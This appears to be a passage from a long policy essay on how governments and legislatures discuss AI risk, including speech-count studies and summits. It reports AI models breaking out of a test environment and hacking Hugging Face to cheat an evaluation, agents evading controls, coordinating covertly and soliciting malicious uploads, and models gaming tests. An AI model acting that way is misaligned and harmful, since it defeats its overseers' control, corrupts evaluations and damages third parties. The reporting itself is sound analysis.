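Britain's recent record gives the crowding-out claim little support. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, Narayan (2026) took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. The promised law on the most powerful models had still not appeared. If fear of superintelligence were taking up the government's time, one would expect that law to have moved ahead of these measures. However, Narayan chose which successes to list, and neither measure deals with biased software or working conditions.

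### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026). The models did it to cheat on an evaluation. People who fear loss of control could now point to an actual incident.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the incident at a hearing the following week. In March, at "Less Hype, More Help", she had asked how AI could speed up laboratory science. She now wanted federal experts in biology, cyber security and nuclear weapons to lead the testing of advanced models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Asad Ramzanali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, agreed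 with her that letting companies certify themselves was not enough.

Narayan's written statement of 7 September described a series of such incidents, at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. AI agents had got around technical controls and reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

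Narayan also gave reasons not to panic. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

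Sceptics can fairly say that none of this involved superintelligence. The Institute stopped its own experiments when it detected a problem, and an AI system that people can stop is very different from the "rogue power" Sobel described. But the incidents show that capable systems can act against their operators' intentions and do damage outside the laboratory, a possibility that critics could previously call a thought experiment.

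The incidents also exposed a gap in the government's policy. Regulation at the point of use applies only once somebody uses a product, but these systems caused trouble while their developers were still testing them. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models when those models broke into its systems. According to Narayan, the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards that applied where they operated, so enforcing those standards more strictly would not have been enough to protect them.

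Ministers kept the policy. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield answered a written question about the dangers of superintelligence by restating Britain's "context-based regulatory approach" for "most AI systems", in a reply published by UK Parliament. "Most" allows for exceptions, but he didn't name any. Three days later Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

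In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and argued that the state also needs people who understand the technology. In September he had announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats, the other to respond when AI agents cause incidents. Ministers can justify this spending without settling whether superintelligence will arrive, because it would be useful either way.

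On 30 November, Andy Burnham went further. He proposed an international compact, set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and had the AI Security Institute publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. One of his proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage the dangers, which means examining AI before anyone uses it. At home, though, he was still asking AI companies to be open about their models and offering to help evaluate them. The cyber security bill he promised to pass puts its duties on essential services, data centres and IT contractors, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

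## How much legislators talk about AI, and how parties differ

Most legislators rarely mention AI in debates. In the first four months of 2026, about one speech in 59 contained a term related to AI or automation, and about one in 174 discussed what AI means for work. These figures come from Chueri and Törnberg, two researchers in Amsterdam who collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. Politicians such as Sanders, Sobel and Khanna are unusual in how much they talk about AI.

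Chueri and Törnberg examined how parties respond to AI's effects on jobs. Their study is good evidence of how often legislators fear job losses or want faster adoption of AI. It does not measure how many fear extinction or loss of control, and it ends before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

### How to count speeches about AI

Chueri and Törnberg had too many speeches to read, 1.5 million in more than a dozen languages, so they narrowed them down in two stages. They first searched for keywords, using dictionaries in each language that covered artificial intelligence, automation and related technologies. They kept the dictionaries broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but couldn't recover any that the search missed. The search produced 19,411 candidates, or 1.28% of the total.

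Chueri and Törnberg then used a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with written instructions to classify whether each candidate speech connected AI with work. The connection could be direct, through discussion of jobs, wages, skills or control over workers, or indirect, for example through productivity. This left 5,317 speeches, 3,076 of them directly relevant. They also used the model to label whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what the speaker wanted done about it. They didn't tell the model which party a speaker belonged to, although some speakers presumably revealed it.

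To find out how often the model was wrong, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches independently. Chueri and Törnberg published the results as percentages, which imply counts close to these:

| | Human: about AI and work | Human: not about AI and work |
|---|---|---|
| Model: about AI and work | 156 | 5 |
| Model: not about AI and work | 7 | 370 |

Precision, the share of the speeches selected by the model that were relevant, was 96.9% (156 of 161). Recall, the share of relevant speeches that the model selected, was 95.7% (156 of 163). Improving one usually lowers the other. For example, a model that selected every speech would have perfect recall but very low precision.

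The model and the human agreed on 97.8% of speeches, but this sounds more impressive than it is. Most of the speeches weren't about work, so a model that rejected all of them would still have agreed with the human 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the model and the human had each said "yes" as often as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on 57.9% of speeches. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

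κ = (0.9777 − 0.5791) / (1 − 0.5791) = 0.947

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time, so 0.947 is very high. The model wrongly included five speeches and left out seven, so the errors nearly cancel out and its total should be only about 1% too low.

The keyword search saves money and also reduces the number of irrelevant speeches the model wrongly accepts. In the test, the model accepted 5 of the 375 irrelevant speeches, or 1.3%. At that rate, if it had read all 1.5 million speeches, it would have wrongly accepted about 20,000, roughly four times the number it would have accepted correctly. The real error rate would probably be lower, because a speech about fishing quotas is easier to reject than one about AI in hospitals. But when relevant speeches are this rare, even an accurate model can accept more irrelevant speeches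 than relevant ones.

The keyword search is also the weakest part of the method. The 95.7% recall applies only to speeches that reached the model, and Chueri and Törnberg don't report in their main text how many relevant speeches the keywords missed. If the search missed one in five, the two stages together would find about 77% of relevant speeches. The search may also work better in some languages than others, which would distort comparisons between countries.

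The labels for threats, opportunities and responses are a little less reliable. Chueri and Törnberg measured them with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The F1 score was 0.893 for threats and opportunities and 0.878 for responses, counting only speeches that the human and the model both considered relevant. These scores pool all the labels, so a rare label could be badly wrong without affecting the score much. A second person then coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult and to include more of the rare responses. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8%, with a kappa of 0.679, and the F1 score for responses fell to 0.828. Errors of this size should not change the broad results, but they might change small differences between parties.

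The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a study of how British MPs talk about AI, reports that its results also depended on how the team filtered the debates and which words it ignored. A researcher can avoid some of these problems by reading everything. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), one researcher coded the themes of six Senate hearings by hand, mostly in passages of about three lines. Close reading can pick up an implied fear that a keyword search would miss, but six hearings are too few to show how common that fear is.

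### How quickly the subject has grown

AI took up more of parliamentary debate in 2026 than in 2023, and a larger part of that debate concerned work.

| | 2023 | January–April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% | 1.6 times |
| Share of AI speeches that concern work | 18.0% | 33.8% | 1.9 times |
| Speeches on AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% | 3.0 times |
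| Other AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% | 1.3 times |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second (for 2026, 1.70% × 33.8% = 0.57%). Speeches on AI and work roughly tripled as a share of debate, while all other talk about AI, including deepfakes and superintelligence, grew by less than a third. Work-related speeches account for about 60% of the overall increase in talk about AI.

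The tripling started from a very low base. In a chamber with 100 speeches a day, 0.57% means about one speech on AI and work every other day. The figures in the first row are less certain than those in the third because they count every speech the keywords found, including false positives. Some of the growth may come from politicians saying "AI" where they would once have said "software". Four months is also short enough that a few long debates on one bill could move the figures.

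Cruder counts go back further. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in legislative records in 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao. Mentions rose by 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. US congressional committee reports contained 136 mentions in the Congress of 2023–24, up from about 74 in the previous one.

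These counts can't be compared with shares of speeches, because Stanford HAI counted each legislative session once, however often members mentioned AI in it. A passing remark therefore counts as much as a six-hour debate, and once AI comes up in nearly every session, the total can hardly rise. The method also gives higher totals to legislatures that meet often and publish a lot. Spain came first in 2024 with 314 mentions, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123, while 18 of the 75 places had none. Chueri and Törnberg, who divided by the number of speeches, found that Taiwan and Singapore talked most about AI and work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at congressional hearings instead.

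### Parties disagree about what AI means for work

One might expect left-wing parties to talk about AI and work more than others, since many of them grew out of the labour movement. Chueri and Törnberg found only small differences in how much each type of party discusses the subject. Liberal parties probably discuss it most and green and radical-left parties least, but the margins of error overlap a good deal. The parties differ much more in what they say:

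| Party family | AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democratic | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Support for adoption and investment |
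| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Support for adoption and investment |

The percentages cover only speeches that take a clear view of AI's effects. They add up to more than 100% because a speaker can describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

Simple averages would be misleading here. If green parties happened to be strongest in countries where everyone worries about AI, they would look more worried than they are. Chueri and Törnberg therefore used a statistical model that estimates the probability, p, that a speech describes AI as, say, a threat:

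log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so the effects can be added without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The model includes the year and the country, so it compares a green party with other parties in the same country and year. It also allows individual parties to differ from their family, but pulls the estimates for parties with few speeches towards the average. This matters because the 5,317 speeches are spread over 936 parties, an average of fewer than six each.

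Radical-right politicians describe AI in much the same way as mainstream conservatives, as something their country must not fall behind in. This is surprising because workers whose jobs machines could do are more likely than others to vote for radical-right parties, which gives those parties' politicians a reason to campaign against automation. Chueri and Törnberg think parties fit a new issue into arguments they already make, and the radical right is more used to talking about national strength than about protections at work. Senator Hawley, who says AI threatens the working man, is an exception among right-wing politicians.

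Social democrats look moderate on average because they give two kinds of speech. They mostly ask for regulation when they describe AI as a threat, and overwhelmingly ask for investment when they describe it as an opportunity. Other parties follow the same pattern, so the policy debate is largely about whether AI will help or harm workers.

"Threat" covers several different fears. Job losses and insecure incomes make up 53.1% of the threats that speakers describe, and employers' control over workers makes up another 19.5%. A further 14.8% concern falling behind in the AI economy, and 12.5% concern a lack of skills. A legislator with either of these last two fears may want more AI.

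Governing parties also talk somewhat more about AI and work than opposition parties do. They more often call AI an opportunity and ask for investment, while opposition parties more often talk about threats and regulation. These differences remain after allowing for country, year and party family, though they are smaller than those between left and right. Ministers have to run the economy and will get the blame if a national AI strategy fails, so they have reason to sound confident. But the comparison can't show that taking office changes anyone's mind. The British Labour Party did become more cautious about regulation after it won power, as Chueri and Törnberg's results would suggest, but it is only one party.

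In Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy, among other countries, speakers more often describe AI as a threat to work. Speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany lean strongly towards describing it as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg included countries with as few as 25 speeches that took a clear view, so the exact ranking means little.

The American result also leaves out many of the politicians most worried about jobs, including Senators Sanders, Hawley and Chris Murphy, because Chueri and Törnberg used only speeches from the lower house of each parliament. The result may therefore understate how worried Congress is, even if it is right about the House of Representatives.

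### What legislators want to do about it

Chueri and Törnberg sorted proposals into four broad types, then looked for more specific topics within each. The language model had written a short English summary of every speech. An algorithm grouped similar summaries, and people named the groups. These topics are rougher than the main categories because nobody checked them against a human coder's labels.

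| Response | Share of all responses | Largest topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%); adoption and public-sector capacity (31.3%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%); safeguards against job losses (27.2%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%); AI talent and research (28.9%) |
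| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%); shorter working hours (36.0%) |

More than half of the responses would speed up AI or help people use it. Much of the money would go into national projects and public services, which the left can support as easily as the right, so this majority doesn't mean that most legislators trust the market. In 2025, for example, a Canadian Liberal presented public investment in AI as a way to create well-paid jobs.

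Even the regulation category contains less resistance to AI than its name suggests. The largest part concerns copyright and creative industries, and another 23.7% is regulation that speakers describe as compatible with innovation. The remaining 40%, only about 9% of all responses, covers safeguards against job losses and rules on how software manages workers. The rules on software, which German Greens and the Left Party have concentrated on, are the smallest topic in the category.

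Legislators mention compensation for people who lose out to automation even less often. Chueri and Törnberg found only 125 mentions in 40 months across 33 parliaments. About 45 of those concerned shorter working hours, which Sanders's staff also proposed in the form of a 32-hour week. Researchers who study automation have usually expected the people it harms to demand help and parties to compete to offer it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these people may not yet be numerous or organised enough for that to happen.

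The 2.3% share for compensation depends partly on definitions. Chueri and Törnberg count a robot tax or a moratorium as regulation, so a speech in favour of halting data centres until Congress shares out AI's wealth could be counted there instead of as compensation. They count courses for workers who lose their jobs as training. If all reskilling of employees counted as compensation, the share would rise to about 12%. The count also leaves out legislators who want higher unemployment benefits for everyone but never mention AI. Compensation would still be well behind investment under any of these definitions. Its share also stays low when Chueri and Törnberg look only at speeches directly about work, and leaving out Taiwan and Singapore doesn't change the pattern.

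Many of the legislators who want investment presumably also want to keep up with other countries. The largest topic among the opportunities that speakers describe is competitiveness and innovation, at 37.8%. But the study cannot distinguish wanting a competitive economy from wanting to reach superintelligence before China. Most of those who ask for money for AI infrastructure may never have thought about superintelligence.

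### How many legislators talk about superintelligence?

No one seems to have published a count of how often "superintelligence" or "existential risk" appears in any parliament's record. The best available substitute is an upper limit, the share of speeches that mention AI at all. A speech about AI escaping human control would almost certainly mention AI, so the keyword search should have found most of them. AI speeches made up only 1.70% of the total in early 2026, and a third of those concerned work. The rest included false positives and speeches about deepfakes, children's safety, weapons, health care and other AI topics, so speeches about extinction or loss of control were probably a very small fraction of 1% of those in lower-house debates.

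That limit applies only to the main debates of lower houses. Parallel Parliament reproduces three House of Lords exchanges on superintelligence from just nine days, 26 January to 3 February 2026. Chueri and Törnberg's collection includes none of them, and it also leaves out committee hearings. At the June 2025 hearing on competition with China, Dusty Johnson thought the evidence had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *C-QUERI* (2025), a collection of questions and answers from congressional hearings, says such exchanges have been difficult to study at scale. Earlier work on party conflict in Congress relied on recorded votes, which miss subjects that never get beyond a committee.

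*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) searches for statements about extreme risks, giving priority to those by government officials and senior academics who advise the government. The search terms included the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". The paper describes its search as neither systematic nor comprehensive, so it can show that officials in both countries have acknowledged such risks, but not how many have.

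A count that ran to the end of 2026 would probably find more. The bills in Britain and the United States that Perrigo (2026) described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* came five months after Chueri and Törnberg's data end. Sinha (2026), writing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* at the end of September, thought that safety concerns had taken over the public conversation about AI that month. But President Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so a simple search for the term would pick up speeches about ordinary software.

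### Scoring every member of Congress

One blogger studied individual politicians instead of speeches, spending a few hundred dollars to have AI models research every member of Congress, according to the blogger's account on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The blogger compared these scores with a measure of how liberal or conservative each member was.

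Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, roughly 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, and members' scores for taking AGI seriously had no obvious relationship with ideology.

The parties differed more in why they cared about AGI. The blogger named 21 members: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders. Sanders and nearly all the Democrats worried at least somewhat about safety. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore, because "one in a 1000 happens". Six of the ten Republicans were mainly or only concerned about losing a race, usually to China. Across Congress, most members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones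 to focus only on China. Otherwise the scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise.

The approach has advantages over counting speeches. It includes senators, committee hearings, interviews and press releases, and one talkative member can't dominate the results. It also comes much closer than Chueri and Törnberg's study to measuring fear of extinction.

The scores are much less reliable. The blogger checked every quotation in the write-up and some of the scores, but did not systematically compare the scores with a human coder's, so there are no precision, recall or kappa figures for them. Some members seem to have made the list on weak evidence. The sentence for Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is only a prediction that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who thinks AGI is impossible could also believe. For Dan Crenshaw of Texas,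 the evidence was a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Jill Tokuda's entry is based on very few public statements.

The count probably has errors in the other direction too. A web search finds members who seek publicity more easily than those who don't, and a member's silence is poor evidence of what they believe. Members also change their minds. Khanna, who wrote to Chinese companies about loss of control in 2026, is not among the 21. So 4% is a rough estimate of how many members had publicly engaged with the idea of AGI by the time of the count. The near-even split between the parties is more believable than the exact number, since only a consistent bias would hide a large gap.

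### How AI became a party issue in American states

State legislatures dealt with AI earlier than Congress did, so there is more evidence on how the parties came to disagree. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports results from a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT. Only 129, about 2%, responded, and 65% of those were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Respondents from the two parties agreed on a good deal. In all, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something innovators could easily deal with.

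Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what regulation should look like. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government rules, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about uses of AI that were already political. 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so each Democratic percentage could be off by around 15 points. The gaps on policing and weapons are too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap on job automation (30% against 18%) might be.

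Jacobson and colleagues then examined the debates behind four state laws. In Idaho in 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican, proposed a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was racially biased, or said the existing bail system was worse. Supporters then stopped talking about bias and argued for transparency, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. With the bias requirement gone, the bill passed unanimously. A trade association for companies that insure bail had helped draft the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a reason to want the software regulated.

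In Illinois, by contrast, agreement between the parties weakened. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. Two years later, legislators added a requirement that some employers report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A stricter 2022 bill, which paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, still won some Republican support. Six academics testified for it, and the companies that opposed it were less experienced lobbyists than the insurers.

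Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI divides the parties when supporters of a bill tie it to an issue the parties already fight over, propose strict rules, or rely on allies whom one party distrusts. Legislators can often choose which existing debate to attach AI to, a strategy the researchers call "subsystem shopping". The Colorado sponsors, for example, presented facial recognition as a question about schools as well as policing. This reading of the four cases is plausible, but all four bills became law, so the sample excludes bills that failed because of party conflict.

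Voting records also suggest that the early agreement was fading. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 32 final votes on state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. At first, AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 they divided them more. Democrats were more likely to support consumer protection bills, while support for economic development bills did not clearly follow party lines. With only about eight votes a year, one or two contentious bills could account for much of the trend. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the parties have moved further apart since 2022, but their data also end in 2022.

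If they are right about the causes, fear of losing control of AI could still unite Republicans and Democrats, because the issue is new and not closely associated with either party. The parties may find it harder to agree on remedies. In the survey, Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more staff and expertise on AI, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create an entire federal department for AI.

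## How government reports and summits have described the future since 2016

In October 2016 the Obama White House said that the prospect of superintelligent machines should have little influence on policy. Ten years later President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Over that decade, governments changed both their views on advanced AI and the words they used for it, but rarely at the same time. British officials became more concerned between 2018 and 2023, before any AI system had caused a disaster. Summit declarations stopped mentioning catastrophe in 2025, although the evidence that people might lose control of AI was getting stronger.

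### Decades away, 2016 to 2018

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came from a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies. The committee agreed with experts in industry that AI as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks would "not be achieved for at least decades". It described the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better ones until people lose control of their future or die out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

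The committee's reasoning has held up better than its timetable. It argued that whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost the same things: deal with the safety and security problems AI already had, and fund long-term research. That is sensible for a government that expects superintelligence in thirty years, because it has time to learn from today's problems. But a government that expects it in three years has to decide whether to let companies build it, and that decision depends on whether the fears are justified. The committee also asked officials to watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior members of the administration, which left room for the government to change its mind.

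The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics law left out a warning about human survival that had appeared in its first draft. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote in the May 2016 draft that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades, in a way that might threaten humanity's ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The version that Parliament passed in February 2017, by 396 votes to 123, kept only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Members had settled on a text that a majority could support, and most of them cared more about its proposals on liability for accidents and the legal status of robots.

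*AI in the UK* (2018) was the work of a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, who would complain in 2026 about the lack of binding rules for powerful models. The committee discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It was more concerned about biased data and the power of large technology companies. It did propose that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". A system that deceived its operators to avoid being shut down would break that principle, although the committee spent little time on such cases.

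The British position had begun to change by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In its National AI Strategy, the government promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The strategy was mostly about investment, skills and regulation, so officials had changed what they were willing to write down but not what they did.

### Britain changes course in 2023

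In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on "pro-innovation" regulation, which left AI to existing regulators. The paper listed existential risk from AGI only as an example of an unlikely but serious danger for officials to monitor. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, and by November the government had an institute to test advanced models.

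Cheung's 2025 study of British policy examines how a perceived crisis changed the government's approach. Nobody could point to a catastrophe, but ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, and prominent researchers had signed open letters about extinction. The 2021 strategy suggests that the crisis sped up a concern officials already had. A government that acts on a sense of crisis may lose interest once the feeling passes, which would help explain why Britain kept its testing institute but still had no binding rules for powerful models three years later.

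A week before the summit, the UK government released a discussion paper on the most capable AI. On its publication page, *Frontier AI* (2023), officials highlighted misuse, social harms and loss of control, and noted that the paper "does not represent government policy". The best-known sentence is in an annex by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future AI, if misaligned or inadequately controlled, could pose an existential threat.

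The office chose this wording because nobody could reliably predict what future models would be able to do, and because a model would have to meet demanding conditions to threaten humanity's existence. It would need some control over systems with very large effects, such as weapons or finance, and would have to manipulate those systems while making people's safeguards ineffective. The office reported that many experts thought this had a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised", but it had no evidence that could reduce the likelihood to zero.

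The external experts who reviewed the main paper disagreed strongly about these dangers. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both take loss of control very seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. A document that has to satisfy all three will probably contain many qualifications. Officials added that the idea of catastrophic loss of control was contested.

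The American and British documents conflict less than they seem to. In 2016 the American committee decided that AI as capable as a person wasn't close and set the danger aside, while in 2023 the British office asked whether anyone could show that the danger was impossible. Neither gave a probability, and someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could have agreed with both. Officials had shifted the burden of proof, perhaps without much changing their estimate of the risk.

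The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, one of which featured a system that appeared to be AGI. The office began with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can restrict access, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each scenario, it worked with outside experts to choose an outcome for each uncertainty and combine the outcomes into a story.

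| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Freely available models act with surprising autonomy | Attacks and accidents catch governments off guard |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems automate work in some sectors | People who lose work lead a public backlash |
| AI "wild west" | Many groups run moderately capable systems | Fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities |
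| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what appears to be AGI | The system passes its safety checks but might be able to get around them |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow and many people lose interest | The expected economic gains do not arrive |

Five uncertainties with just two possible outcomes each would produce 32 combinations, so the five scenarios cover a small part of what could happen. The office did not say how likely any of them was, and none ends in extinction. Planners use scenarios to look for policies that would help in several futures. For example, a government that can test models would be better prepared for the first and fourth scenarios and would waste little money in the fifth. The rapid progress in the cyber tests that Narayan cited to Parliament in 2026 makes the fifth look unlikely.

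On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. One of the dangerous abilities the order listed was "the evasion of human control or oversight". President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four international summits followed between November 2023 and February 2026, each with a different emphasis.

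| Summit | Official title | What governments agreed to say about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "Severe risks", including AI that can "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Safety in general terms, alongside market concentration, work and energy use |
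| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "Security in AI systems", through voluntary measures that industry leads |

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the declaration at Bletchley. They were especially concerned about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned the control of AI only briefly. The ministers' statement in Seoul, which China did not join, was more specific. It listed ways a model could evade oversight, such as deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

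Sixteen companies also made commitments in Seoul, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Although each company chose its own limits, no later summit has produced a comparable commitment to stop under certain conditions.

The roughly 60 signatories of the Paris statement praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat the warnings about catastrophe or AI evading oversight. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President J.D. Vance, who thought there was already too much talk of safety, told the summit he had come to discuss "AI opportunity".

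A year later in New Delhi, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). His own speech covered the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, found the New Delhi declaration much closer than Bletchley's to the Trump administration's position. Kratsios favoured regulating AI sector by sector, much as British ministers do.

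Changes of host and government explain this shift better than changes in the evidence do. France and India each wanted a summit about investment and access to AI, and the United States had a new president. A text that suits 60 governments is also likely to be blander than one that suits 28. Some officials may have decided that catastrophe was less likely than they had thought in 2023, but they published no reasons.

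The experts that governments had asked to assess the evidence became more worried about some of it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, they judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. That would require a system with the ability, inclination and opportunity to undermine oversight. But AI was improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help.

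The experts also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous ability, which is a particular problem for the British and American policy of relying on tests. The experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Some thought it implausible, while others thought it likely enough, given how severe it could be, to deserve attention now.

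### Safety returns to the text

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina still described AI almost entirely as a way to make factories and small businesses more productive, although OpenAI had already disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) opens by promising "a new era of industry".

Other leaders reacted to the incidents within weeks. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, cited "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor China had joined the call. The signatories were therefore asking for control over systems mostly outside their jurisdiction.

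In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By 2026 she wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Slowing development has costs, some of which European companies would bear, so her position has changed in substance as well as wording.

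The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), hosted by France and published on 10 November, describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and beyond the power of any single state or company to manage. The Prime Minister of Canada issued the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories began with the economic and scientific benefits, as governments had in New Delhi, and presented safety as the foundation for adopting AI widely. This makes the declaration easier to sign for a government focused on growth, but it leaves open what the signatories would do if safety required using less AI.

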